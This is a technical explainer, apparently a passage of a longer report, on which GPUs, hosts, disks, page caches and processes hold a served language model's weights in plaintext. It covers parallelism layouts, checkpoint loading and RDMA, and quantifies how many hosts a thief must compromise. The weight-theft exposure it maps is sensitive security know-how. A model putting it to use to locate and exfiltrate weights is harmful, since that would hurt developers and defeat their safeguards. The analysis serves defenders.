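# Who holds a model's weights in plaintext when it is served across many GPUs

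## What counts as holding a model's weights in plaintext?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and then used to compute every token. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, while an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre graphics processor (GPU), has 80 gigabytes of memory. Companies that serve such models therefore spread the weights over many GPUs, often in several machines. Some also use separate groups of machines to read the prompt and write the answer. Each of these choices affects where the weights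 are and who could copy them.

A thief who copies a model's weights has most of what they need to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief would run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Encryption prevents this only while the thief lacks the key. The question therefore concerns plaintext, meaning unencrypted data, because a thief can use weights that a GPU has loaded but not an encrypted file on a storage server.

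### The machines and the request

A serving machine, or host, is usually one server with eight GPUs, ordinary processors and main memory, called host memory. Each GPU has its own high-bandwidth memory in the same package as its processor. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this with the conventional memory attached to ordinary processors. Fast links such as NVLink join GPUs within a machine or rack, and networks such as InfiniBand join machines in different racks.

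Each GPU normally has its own worker process, called a rank, that controls it. The part of the weights on one GPU is called a shard, and software can split the weights into shards in several ways. The GPUs that together hold one complete copy of the weights and run the model form a serving unit. Identical serving units are called replicas.

Answering a request takes two phases. In prefill, the GPUs process the whole prompt at once. For each token, they compute attention keys and values, vectors used to process later tokens, and store them in the key-value (KV) cache. In decode, the GPUs generate the answer token by token, reading the cache and adding to it at every step.

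Computing speed limits prefill and memory limits decode, so some operators give each phase its own pool of machines, which is called disaggregated serving. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving*, part of the documentation for its Dynamo serving software, describes a prefill engine that computes the KV cache and sends it directly from its own GPU memory to that of a decode engine, which then writes the answer. Such transfers can use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. The KV cache consists of activations, the intermediate values that a model computes from the user's prompt for one request. Activations are not weights, though both are stored in GPU memory.

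### Why the GPU needs the actual numbers

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying blocks of weights by activations. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. Encrypted storage and encrypted links can protect the weights on their way to the chip. Trusted execution environments, which use hardware-isolated memory that even the operating system cannot read, can keep outsiders away from where the weights are decrypted, but the weights are still plaintext inside them.

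The known way around this is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Multiplying two ciphertexts and decrypting the result gives the product of the original numbers, or an approximation of it in the scheme that language-model researchers mostly use. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

Encrypted inference has become much faster. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a paper on encrypted model files, reports that a model of about 100 million weights needed several minutes for one encrypted pass. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running BERT-Base, which is roughly that size, in 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system.

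Encrypted inference remains slow for bigger models. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, about a hundred words, with Meta's open eight-billion-weight model Llama-3-8B on one H100 data-centre GPU. A different implementation, by You and colleagues, cut prefill for 128 encrypted tokens to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. The largest models are tens to hundreds of times bigger than Llama-3-8B, so the 2025 judgement still holds for them, though by a shrinking margin.

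A bigger obstacle than speed for a secret model is that these systems encrypt the prompt but not the weights. Fan and colleagues state that the server "holds the model weights in plaintext" and treat the weights as public. Much of the performance depends on that choice, because each step that applies the weights then multiplies an encrypted value by a plain one. Encrypting the weights would turn each of those steps into a multiplication of two encrypted values, which takes substantially more computation, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). The key would also need guarding, because under a single-key scheme, whoever can decrypt the answers can decrypt the weights.

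Secure multi-party computation instead has several parties each hold secret shares of the data and compute together over many rounds of messages, on the assumption that they don't collude. A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Despite the similar name, a shard is not a secret share, because whoever holds it can read the weights it contains.

### Four levels of holding

A plaintext weight holder is any memory, process or machine that contains some of a model's weights in unencrypted form. The definition covers four levels, so a count of holders means little unless the reader knows which level it refers to.

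Every current serving system has to hold the weights in plaintext in GPU memory. According to NVIDIA, a decode engine divides this memory among the weights, buffers for activations and communication, intermediate results and the KV cache. The weights stay there for as long as the engine runs. They may stay longer if the memory isn't properly cleared after a job, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next customer on shared hardware may then be able to read what the last one left behind.

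Host memory holds the weights in plaintext in many systems but not all. Weights usually pass through the host on their way from storage to the GPU. If the host decrypts them, its memory holds plaintext for at least as long as loading takes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the GPU can obtain the decryption key, so the host passes along ciphertext it cannot read.

A process that can read the weights also counts as holding them, even if it never reads them, because an attacker who takes over the process can then read them too. Each rank can read its own shard by design. On an ordinary machine, the operating system's kernel can read the memory of every rank, and so can a debugging tool with enough privileges. This is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic want a protected environment to shut out the kernel and disable breakpoints, traces and memory dumps.

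The last level is whoever controls the machine:

- An administrator can start a process that reads whatever the ranks can read.
- A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical host, can read the memory of its guests unless the hardware prevents it.
- Below the operating system sits the baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that lets staff restart and repair a server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson note that it can change boot settings and install firmware independently of the operating system, and that researchers have found flaws in such controllers that give full remote access.
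- Devices with direct memory access, such as the network adapters behind RDMA, can read memory without asking the processor. How much they can reach depends on which regions the software has opened to them.

The same equipment can have very different numbers of holders depending on whether they are counted by GPU memory, machine or control. An eight-GPU host that serves a model has eight holders by GPU memory and one by machine. A fleet of a thousand such hosts may have a single holder by control, if one cloud administrator account covers them all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to this kind of control when they discuss the control plane, the administrative interfaces through which someone can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure whole services.

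### Four measures and a fleet of 16 GPUs

Four measures describe how a fleet exposes its weights. The number of holders is a count at a stated level. The number of complete copies is the number of shard sets that each make up the whole model. The smallest complete set is the fewest machines that together hold every weight, and so the fewest a thief would have to break into to steal the whole model. The number of network paths into holders is the number of connections through which an intruder elsewhere might reach a machine that holds weights.

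A toy example shows how these can differ. A model fits on four GPUs, and the fleet has 16 GPUs in four hosts of four (smaller hosts than usual, to keep the numbers small). A front-end machine without weights passes requests to the hosts. The path count includes each pair of machines that exchange traffic to answer requests, provided at least one of them holds weights. It assumes that all the hosts in a serving unit talk to one another, and it leaves out storage and management networks, which add further paths to every host that holds weights.

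| Layout | Holders (GPU memories) | Complete copies | Smallest complete set (hosts) | Network paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four replicas, one on each host | 16 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One serving unit across all four hosts | 16 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Four replicas, each across all four hosts, every host storing one quarter of the model four times | 16 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Two prefill hosts and two decode hosts, a whole model on each | 16 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
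| One replica on one host, no weights on the others | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing four separate replicas with one large serving unit cuts the number of complete copies from four to one, so a thief must break into four hosts instead of one to get a complete copy. The number of holders stays the same, although each GPU holds a sixteenth of the model instead of a quarter. The number of paths rises from four to seven because the hosts must exchange data for every token, which gives an intruder on one host a working connection to the other three.

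The number of copies doesn't determine the size of the smallest set of hosts that together hold the whole model. For example, a fleet might store four replicas of a model, each split into quarters across the same four hosts. If each host stores its own quarter of the model, the same one for all four replicas, no host has more than a quarter. If each host stores a different quarter for each replica, every host has the whole model.

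In this example, splitting the four hosts into prefill and decode pools changes only the paths. The number of paths doubles because the front end still reaches all four hosts, and each prefill host must also be able to send its cache to each decode host.

The single replica on a single host does best on three measures, but a single break-in is enough to expose the whole model, and it can serve only about a quarter of the traffic. In practice, performance drives much of the choice. NVIDIA advises that adding ranks frees memory for the KV cache, but the extra communication can slow each GPU down.

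### The case for fewer copies

Most of the interest in counting copies comes from security advice that predates the spread of these layouts. RAND's 2024 report sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. At the second, aimed at professional but opportunistic hackers, RAND calls it critical to centralise all copies of the weights on "a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems", because many other controls depend on it. An organisation can't monitor a copy it doesn't know about, and RAND assumes that researchers will make such copies, for instance by moving weights to a separate server to work on them. It asks for either a mechanism that prevents this or regular searches of the network for such copies. It also warns that a thief needs only one less secure copy, even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

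The third level, which adds insiders and criminal syndicates to the threat, is stricter. Weights should be kept in a small number of centrally managed locations. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one. All this rests on expert judgement from interviews with 32 specialists, not on measured outcomes. RAND reports that the experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and began to differ over details at the third.

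RAND's rule on new copies explicitly covers duplicating a production model, which makes it hard to apply to modern serving software. NVIDIA's system lets operators add prefill and decode workers while the service runs, and a planning component can shift GPUs between the two pools automatically. Each new worker needs weights in its GPU memory, and getting an executive's approval every time traffic rises would be impractical. However, RAND's rule allows approval of a predetermined number of copies, so an operator could get a maximum fleet size approved in advance and let the software add workers within that limit.

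In 2024, RAND considered its fifth security level, protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, out of reach. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities at that level, with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, and argues that proven technology is enough to build them now. Because these facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

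The 2024 advice concerns both the number of copies and the number of systems that hold them, and a serving fleet can reduce one while increasing the other. In the toy fleet, one replica on one host satisfies the advice best because there is only one copy and one system to watch. If that copy is spread over four hosts, the defender has to watch four systems, but a thief has to break into all four to get the whole copy. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the hosts would be compromised independently. If one stolen administrator credential opens all of them, the thief only has to log in three more times.

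## How do tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism divide the weights?

The way serving software divides a model determines how many hosts a thief must break into. The software can split each weight matrix across GPUs (tensor parallelism), place whole layers on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism), or spread out the experts, which are sub-networks that many large models contain (expert parallelism). Operators often combine these methods, and the combination determines how many GPUs make up a serving unit, and so how many complete copies of the model a fleet contains.

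### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism (TP) slices individual weight matrices. Every GPU in the unit stores a piece of each large matrix, and all of them work on the same tokens at the same time. A 4×4 matrix on two GPUs is enough to show the method. Suppose four activations, x = (1, 2, 1, 3), enter a layer with these weights:

```
      1  0  2  1
W  =  2  1  0  1
      0  3  1  0
      1  2  1  2
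```

The layer computes xW. To get the first output, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in the first column of W and adds up the results: 1×1 + 2×2 + 1×0 + 3×1 = 8. The other three columns give 11, 6 and 9.

| Split | GPU | Weights it stores | Activations it needs | Its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By columns | A | Columns 1 and 2 | All four | (8, 11) |
| By columns | B | Columns 3 and 4 | All four | (6, 9) |
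| By rows | A | Rows 1 and 2 | The first two, (1, 2) | (5, 2, 2, 3) |
| By rows | B | Rows 3 and 4 | The last two, (1, 3) | (3, 9, 4, 6) |

A column split leaves each GPU with two finished outputs. If the next step needs all four, the GPUs send each other their halves, an exchange that engineers call an all-gather. After a row split, each GPU has four numbers, but every one of them is only part of a sum. For the first output, GPU A has 5 and GPU B has 3. The GPUs add their numbers position by position to get (8, 11, 6, 9), which is an all-reduce. (Textbooks that write the product as Wx, with the weights first, swap the roles of rows and columns.)

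Either way, each GPU stores eight of the sixteen weights unchanged, and the GPUs exchange only activations. Joining the two pieces restores W.

Real systems combine column and row splits to reduce communication. The AWS documentation *Tensor Parallelism (TP)* describes how OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B is divided across eight cores of Amazon's own AI chips. In an attention layer, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, the cores split the first matrices by columns and the last one by rows. Each core's outputs from the first step are exactly the inputs its slice of the last matrix needs, so the cores communicate only once per attention layer, to add up their partial sums at the end. The cores also divide the table that turns tokens into activations. It has 201,088 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and each core stores 25,136 of them.

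### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism (PP) keeps every matrix whole and gives different layers to different GPUs. AWS's *Tensor parallelism*, part of its guide to training large models, contrasts this with TP. If a four-layer model runs on two GPUs, GPU A could store layers 1 and 2 and GPU B layers 3 and 4. GPU A runs its layers and sends the resulting activations to GPU B, which finishes the computation. Each GPU again has half of the weights, but GPU A has two intact layers and nothing of the other two, whereas under TP it would have a slice of all four.

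LMSYS, the research organisation behind the open-source serving engine SGLang, describes a large example in *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. For prefill, SGLang cuts the model's 93 layers into eight stages of about 12 layers, with one GPU per stage. It also cuts the prompt into chunks, so the first stage can start on the second chunk while the second stage works on the first chunk.

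The main advantage of pipeline parallelism is that a GPU can send on its results while it computes the next chunk. Under tensor parallelism, all the GPUs have to wait for an all-reduce in every layer. On eight GB300s, a recent NVIDIA GPU, LMSYS measured the pipeline's prefill capacity at 1.45 to 1.72 times that of a layout that split every layer across the same GPUs. The pipeline did worse only when it had a single request to work on.

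Operators often combine pipeline and tensor parallelism. In a layout called PP2-TP8, the model has two pipeline stages and eight GPUs split the weight matrices within each stage, so a complete copy takes 2 × 8 = 16 GPUs.

### Expert parallelism

Most of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, a small component called the router picks only a few experts to process each token. GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer and uses four per token. Expert parallelism (EP) places whole experts on different GPUs.

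According to AWS's *Expert Parallelism (EP)*, TP on eight cores gives each core an eighth of every one of the 32 experts, while EP gives each core four complete experts, which take up the same number of bytes. In AWS's example, the router sends a token to experts 2, 7, 15 and 28 (counting from zero), which are on four different cores. Each of those cores computes its expert's output and multiplies it by the router's score for that expert, and the other four cores contribute zeros. An all-reduce over the eight cores then gives the finished output.

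Expert parallelism avoids slices that are too thin to use the hardware well. In AWS's example, tensor parallelism over 64 ranks would leave each rank with slices 48 numbers wide. A GPU can also combine the two methods by storing half of the experts and only a quarter of each, as NVIDIA's *Parallelism in TensorRT LLM* describes for one of the company's serving engines.

EP can divide work unevenly. If many tokens are routed to the same expert, the GPU that stores it falls behind and the others wait. Some operators therefore store copies of busy experts on other GPUs. Others use TP for the experts instead, which spreads the work evenly but requires more communication.

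### Weights that every GPU stores in full

No layout splits all the weights. According to AWS, its software copies three components whole to every rank under tensor parallelism: the router, the biases (small correction terms) and the normalisation weights, which keep activations in a workable range. Every rank needs the full router so that all ranks select the same experts.

These components are tiny. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, the router has one row of 7,168 numbers for each of 384 experts in each of 61 layers. That makes about 168 million weights, or about 0.01% of the model.

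Other exceptions depend on the model. Attention layers run many computations, called heads, in parallel, and TP gives each rank some of them. GPT-OSS-20B has only eight key-value heads, so with 16 cores each head has to be stored on two cores. NVIDIA also says its software leaves a matrix in the attention layers of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier DeepSeek model, unsplit under TP.

The largest copies come from data-parallel (DP) attention, which operators choose deliberately. Each GPU handles the attention layers for its own group of requests and holds a full copy of the attention weights, while the experts remain spread over the whole unit. *Expert Parallel Deployment*, from the documentation for vLLM, another open-source serving engine, gives a command that serves the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3 this way on one eight-GPU host. Each GPU then holds all the attention weights and an eighth of the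 experts.

Operators use DP attention because it saves more memory in the KV cache than the duplicate weights take up. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V3 models use a form of attention that compresses the keys and values into a single shared block, which TP cannot divide by heads. Every GPU therefore has to keep the same cache under TP, whereas DP attention keeps each request's cache on only one GPU, so the unit can serve many more requests.

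Shared experts, which process every token regardless of what the router picks, are usually handled the same way as attention. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an option that LMSYS built for its DeepSeek fleet of 96 H100s, which also gives every GPU its own copy of the ordinary feed-forward layers.

LMSYS found that DP attention would take too much memory for Kimi K3, because it would put about 72 GB of attention weights on every GPU, nearly filling an H100. For decode, SGLang instead splits the cache by position in the text, so with eight GPUs each one stores the entries for every eighth token. This increased the room for cached text about 7.9 times without copying the attention weights.

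### How much of the model one GPU holds

The share of the model on one GPU follows from three numbers. M is the size of the weights in bytes, R is the size of the part that every rank stores in full, and t is the number of ranks in the serving unit. Each rank stores all of R and an equal part of the rest, so its share is

(R + (M − R)/t) / M

The share is about 1/t when R is close to zero, as under plain tensor parallelism. If R is large, each added rank reduces the share by less and less, because the share never falls below R/M.

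DeepSeek has published enough about V4-Pro to estimate both M and R. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the files of the preview release at about 865 GB, with the experts at four bits per weight and most of the rest at eight. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, gives the layer dimensions. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million weights. A token passes through six routed experts in each of the 61 layers, which comes to about 24 billion weights. The model uses 49 billion weights per token in total, so the other 25 billion must belong to the parts that every token passes through, mainly attention and the shared experts. At one byte each, these weights make R about 25 GB, or 3% of the model.

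Under DP attention, the formula then gives these values:

| GPUs in the unit | Weights on each GPU | Share of the model | Share if nothing were copied | Whole experts per layer on each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 130 GB | 15% | 12.5% | 48 |
| 16 | 78 GB | 9% | 6.3% | 24 |
| 32 | 51 GB | 6% | 3.1% | 12 |

A unit of 32 GPUs stores about 1,640 GB in total, nearly twice the size of the model, but it contains only one complete copy because it has 32 sets of attention weights and one set of experts.

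The formula needs two adjustments for some layouts. If operators add r extra copies of busy experts to a layer with E different experts, each rank stores (E + r)/t experts for that layer instead of E/t. The expert part of the formula, (M − R)/t, is then multiplied by (E + r)/E. The other adjustment applies when small groups of GPUs share the attention work. In an example from vLLM's documentation, eight GPUs form four pairs. Each pair splits one copy of the attention weights, while the experts are spread over all eight GPUs, so each rank stores R/2 instead of R.

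A thief who breaks into a host gets all the weights on its GPUs, but duplicate weights count only once. A host with g ranks therefore yields the fraction (R + g(M − R)/t) / M of the model. For V4-Pro under DP attention, that is about 51% from one host of a two-host unit and 27% from one host of a four-host unit.

### Six published layouts for one model

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, from August 2026, shows how much the size of a unit can vary for the same weights. The tests used hosts with eight H20s, data-centre GPUs much weaker than NVIDIA's newest. The decode hosts had 141 GB of memory per GPU and the prefill hosts 96 GB.

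In the layout names, PP multiplies the number of GPUs, but DP16-EP16 is one group of 16 GPUs that uses DP for attention and EP for the experts, and CP8-TP8 is one group of eight. CP is context parallelism, in which each GPU processes a share of the prompt's tokens. The shares of the model are estimates from the formula, using the 865 GB checkpoint and assuming stages of equal size.

| Layout | Phase | GPUs per complete copy | Hosts per complete copy | Share of the model on one GPU | Why operators choose it |
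|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP8 | Decode | 8 | 1 | 13% | Fastest for a single request, but with little room for the KV cache |
| PP2-TP8 | Decode | 16 | 2 | 6% | Still fast, with room for several long requests |
| DP16-EP16 | Decode | 16 | 2 | 9% | High throughput per GPU |
| DP32-EP32 | Decode | 32 | 4 | 6% | Twice as many long requests per GPU as DP16-EP16 |
| PP2-CP8-TP8 | Prefill | 16 | 2 | 7% | Short wait for the first token on shorter prompts |
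| PP4-CP8-TP8 | Prefill | 32 | 4 | 4% | Short wait for the first token on long prompts |

For decode, the main reason to use more hosts is to make room for the KV cache. With TP8 on one host, the weights take about 108 GB of each GPU's 141 GB, which leaves 33 GB for the cache and everything else. PP2-TP8 uses two hosts, which halves the weights on each GPU and leaves about 87 GB. With a context of a million tokens, one host can serve one request at a time, and two hosts can serve four.

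For a single request, PP2-TP8 generated 148 to 174 tokens per second, while the one-host layout generated 183 to 271, depending on prompt length. LMSYS recommends the slower PP2-TP8 layout for production and keeps the one-host layout as a benchmark.

The DP layouts involve a similar trade-off. Going from 16 to 32 GPUs doubles the number of million-token requests each GPU can handle, from two to four, but sends more of the traffic between experts across hosts. At 16 and 32 simultaneous requests per GPU, the 16-GPU unit was 3.6% to 20% faster per GPU in the cases LMSYS plotted.

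Prefill machines do not keep caches for long, so the wait for the first token matters more there than spare memory. A longer pipeline helps only if the prompt has enough chunks to keep all its stages busy. With a million-token prompt, four stages cut the wait from 79 seconds to 44. With 32,000 tokens, two stages were about 20% faster than four.

Both prefill layouts use CP because most of V4's attention can't be divided by heads, as LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) explains. Each of the eight GPUs in a stage applies the same attention weights to its own tokens, so each stores all of that stage's attention weights. The experts use TP rather than EP because popular experts slowed the whole group down in tests with realistic traffic.

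LMSYS chose all six layouts for performance, but the number of hosts a thief would need to get the whole model ranges from one to four. One host is enough with TP8, while DP32-EP32 and the four-stage prefill layout each require four.

### Bigger GPUs and smaller numbers

The smallest possible unit depends on how much fits on one GPU. Let m be the memory of one GPU and k the part of it that the operator sets aside for the KV cache and other working data. The weights must fit in the remaining space, so the number of ranks t has to satisfy

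t ≥ (M − R) / (m − R − k)

For V4-Pro under TP, R is close to zero. If the operator sets aside 30 GB on each 141 GB GPU, the result is 7.8, so eight GPUs are enough. Setting aside 80 GB for the cache raises the result to 14.2, which in practice means 16 GPUs and a second host. More memory per GPU or fewer bytes per weight reduces the number of GPUs needed.

The layouts recommended in SGLang's *DeepSeek V4* and *Kimi K3* depend strongly on GPU memory. Both models ship with four-bit experts.

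| GPU | Memory per GPU | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion weights) | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 GPUs, two hosts | 32 GPUs, four hosts |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 GPUs, one host | 16 GPUs, two hosts |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 GPUs, one host | 8 GPUs, one host |
| GB300 (four GPUs per host) | 288 GB | 4 GPUs, one host | 8 GPUs, two hosts |

These are starting points rather than minimums, and for Kimi K3, SGLang has fully tested only the B300 versions. Still, newer hardware can reduce the smallest complete set from four H100 hosts to one B300 host without any change to the model. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends a single host of eight B300s, or eight of AMD's MI355X GPUs, as the easiest way to run the model.

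Lower precision also lets the weights fit on fewer GPUs. On H200s, SGLang needs one host for V4-Pro with four-bit experts and two hosts for an eight-bit version. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports that the 671-billion-weight model ran on two GB300s at four bits and needed four at eight bits, so a four-GPU host could hold two complete copies of the four-bit version. The four-bit files are also about half the size, which leaves a thief less data to move.

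A smaller unit can also have higher throughput per GPU. In vLLM's prefill test, DeepSeek-V3.2 at four bits on two GPUs had 1.8 times the throughput per GPU of the eight-bit version. Spreading the four-bit version over four GPUs gave a gain of only 14%, because each GPU had too little work to make full use of its processor.

Lower precision makes single-host copies possible, but whether a fleet uses them depends on how much cache the operator needs. LMSYS kept its 16-GPU PP2-TP8 layout when it moved the experts from eight bits to four, and the number of tokens each GPU could cache rose 4.47 times. A thief would still have had to take weights from two hosts to get a full copy.

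A model that barely fits leaves little memory for long conversations. The formula gives about 130 GB of weights per GPU for V4-Pro on eight H200s with DP attention, leaving 11 GB of each GPU's 141 GB. vLLM caps the context at 800,000 tokens for that layout, below the model's maximum of one million. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a set of deployment recipes, caps it at 86,016 tokens on H200s because memory is limited. Eight B200s, which have more memory each, can handle the full million. An operator with many long requests might well choose two H200 hosts even though one can hold the model.

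Several copies of a smaller model can fit on a host's worth of GPUs. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists a test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lighter model in the same family, on eight NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs. Two prefill units use two GPUs each and one decode unit uses the other four, so the eight GPUs hold three complete copies of the model.

### From GPUs to complete copies

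If all the units in a fleet are the same size, the number of complete copies is the number of GPUs divided by the number of GPUs per unit. If the sizes differ, the total is the sum of the copies at each size, as in the Vera Rubin test, where 4/2 + 4/4 = 3. vLLM (2026) has added a command that grows or shrinks a unit without a restart and redistributes the experts over the new number of GPUs, so a count based on the original configuration may be out of date.

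A fleet of 1,024 GPUs in 128 hosts that serves V4-Pro contains 128 complete copies of the weights with TP8, 64 with PP2-TP8 or DP16-EP16, and 32 with DP32-EP32. As in the 16-GPU example, every GPU holds plaintext weights in all four configurations.

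## Where else on a serving machine do plaintext weights sit?

In a four-host unit that serves DeepSeek-V4-Pro with DP attention, one host's GPUs hold about 27% of the model. That host often has the rest on its disk or in its main memory, because serving software loads, saves and rearranges more of the weights than the host's GPUs hold.

### From disk to GPU

A model arrives as a checkpoint, a set of files that together contain all its weights. When vLLM downloads a model, it fetches every weight file, even if the host will run only part of the model. For one older file format, vLLM can also write a second copy of the weights to disk in a layout that loads faster.

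An operator can instead keep one checkpoint on a shared volume that every host mounts. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* gives the example of Kimi-K2.7-Code, a trillion-weight model running on two hosts with eight H100s each. Each GPU stores about 37 GiB of weights, so one host's GPUs hold about half of the model. But both hosts mount the complete 554 GiB checkpoint, so a thief who breaks into either one and can read the volume gets the whole model, unless the files are encrypted.

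Reading the checkpoint files leaves another copy in the page cache, spare main memory where the operating system keeps recently read file data to speed up repeat reads. vLLM memory-maps the checkpoint by default, so the operating system loads pieces of a file as a rank reads them. If the files are on a network file system and fit within 90% of the available memory, the ranks divide the files among themselves and read them into the page cache in advance.

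### Does a rank read only its own slice?

A rank often reads many more weights than it keeps. Under tensor parallelism, vLLM's standard loading code reads a whole matrix and cuts out the rank's part. *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (2025) describes the same practice for the widely used safetensors file format, where the serving software slices each matrix in host memory and then copies the slice to the GPU. The vLLM code change *lazy TP weight loading via SafetensorsSlice* makes each rank fetch only its part from disk.

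Expert parallelism can waste even more reading. vLLM developer esmeetu (2026), in *[Performance][Model Loader] Skip non-local expert weights during EP model loading* reports that when Kimi-K2.5's experts were spread over eight ranks, every rank read the full 591 GB checkpoint and kept about 144 GB. The developer added a filter that skips other ranks' experts before reading them. The figures imply that every rank needs the same 80 GB or so of weights, and that the experts take up the other 511 GB. With the filter, a host with four of the eight ranks would therefore read about 336 GB, or 57% of the model. The filter doesn't help with checkpoints that pack a layer's experts into a single block, as GPT-OSS does.

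LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a test in which eight SGLang ranks loaded Ling-2.6-1T, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Ant Group. Each rank read only about 120 GB of the roughly 1 TB checkpoint, but all eight were on the same host, so together they still read the whole model.

Filtering which files a rank reads saves time, but an intruder who has taken over the rank can still open the others. To confine a host to its own shards, the operator has to split the checkpoint in advance and give each host only its own files. vLLM can load checkpoints split in this way, with each worker reading only its own shard. But vLLM offers this feature as a faster way to load large models, and if all the pieces are on one shared volume, every host can still reach the whole model.

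### Copies in host memory

Some features keep weights in main memory on purpose. The loading method in AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability* can place a full checkpoint in shared memory, where each process reads the part it needs.

vLLM's *Sleep Mode* frees a GPU for other work without stopping the server. At level 1, it copies the weights to main memory and restores them on waking. At level 2, it discards them, and the operator has to load them again. vLLM describes the weight memory after a level 2 sleep as "undefined" until the reload, which doesn't guarantee that anything has erased the old contents.

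Offloading can put several complete copies on one host. vLLM's *Distributed Layerwise Offload* (2026) deals with image and video models that are too big for GPU memory. Each GPU holds only two layers at a time and fetches the others from main memory. In the older design, every rank keeps a full copy in main memory, so a host running a 124 GB model on four ranks holds four complete copies, or 496 GB, even though its GPUs hold very little of the model. In vLLM's newer design, each rank stores a quarter of the model, which leaves one complete copy on the host.

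Weights may also be kept in GPU memory so that an engine can restart quickly. Loading Ling-2.6-1T from disk took about 495 seconds, and LMSYS cut this to 0.63 seconds by giving the weights to a separate background process on each GPU, called a weight cache daemon. When an engine restarts, it connects to the daemon through a local socket, a channel between processes on the same machine, and gets access to the weights already in GPU memory. The engine and the daemon share a single copy, so two processes hold the weights. vLLM has a similar feature.

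Stopping the engine clears some of these places but not others:

| Location | Weights it can contain | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Local disk or shared volume | The whole model | Someone deletes the files |
| Page cache | Whatever the ranks have read, often the whole model | Other programs need the memory, an administrator empties the cache, or the machine restarts |
| Sleep Mode backup | The shards of the host's ranks | The worker processes exit |
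| Weight cache daemon | The shards of the host's ranks, in GPU memory | The daemon and every engine that uses it exit |

The page cache is the easiest place to overlook. In esmeetu's speed tests, it still held data from earlier runs, and emptying it by hand required administrator rights.

### Expert load balancing

Software can automate the copying of busy experts to other GPUs. DeepSeek's Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB), which both SGLang and vLLM have adopted, moves and duplicates experts while the model is running. It works in five steps:

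1. The operator reserves room for extra copies, called redundant experts. In an example from LMSYS, 32 redundant experts join the 256 in each layer of DeepSeek-V3, which makes 288 slots. On 72 GPUs, that is four slots per GPU.
2. As the model runs, the software counts how many tokens go to each expert. vLLM adds up these counts across all ranks over a sliding window.
3. At set intervals, the balancer computes a new layout. It may copy the busiest expert several times, or place a fairly busy expert on the same GPU as some that the router rarely picks.
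4. SGLang copies the experts that each GPU now needs into GPU memory in the background, while the GPUs continue to answer requests. It takes them from main memory if the operator chose to load them there in advance, and otherwise from memory-mapped files on disk.
5. A copy within the GPU's memory then replaces the old experts with the new ones.

With nine hosts of eight GPUs, as in the decode pool that LMSYS tested, each host has 32 of the 288 slots, so its GPUs hold at most an eighth of the experts in any layer. But the next layout can assign any expert to any GPU, so a host that fetches experts from its own disk or main memory has to store all of them there. Loading them in advance can put the whole set in main memory. The host then holds more than its shard, although its GPUs still hold only theirs.

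vLLM avoids this during rebalancing by sending experts from GPU to GPU. It still needs the full set at startup. After esmeetu's loading filter came out, another developer, Elvir Crncevic, found that it left redundant slots filled with zeros, because the experts that belonged there had been assigned to other ranks. The model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from about 0.95 to 0.08. vLLM now switches the filter off when load balancing is on, so every rank reads all the experts again.

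Rebalancing also gives a patient intruder more of the model over time. Suppose each new layout gave a host a random ninth of the slots. The chance that the host has held a given expert with one copy at least once after k layouts would be

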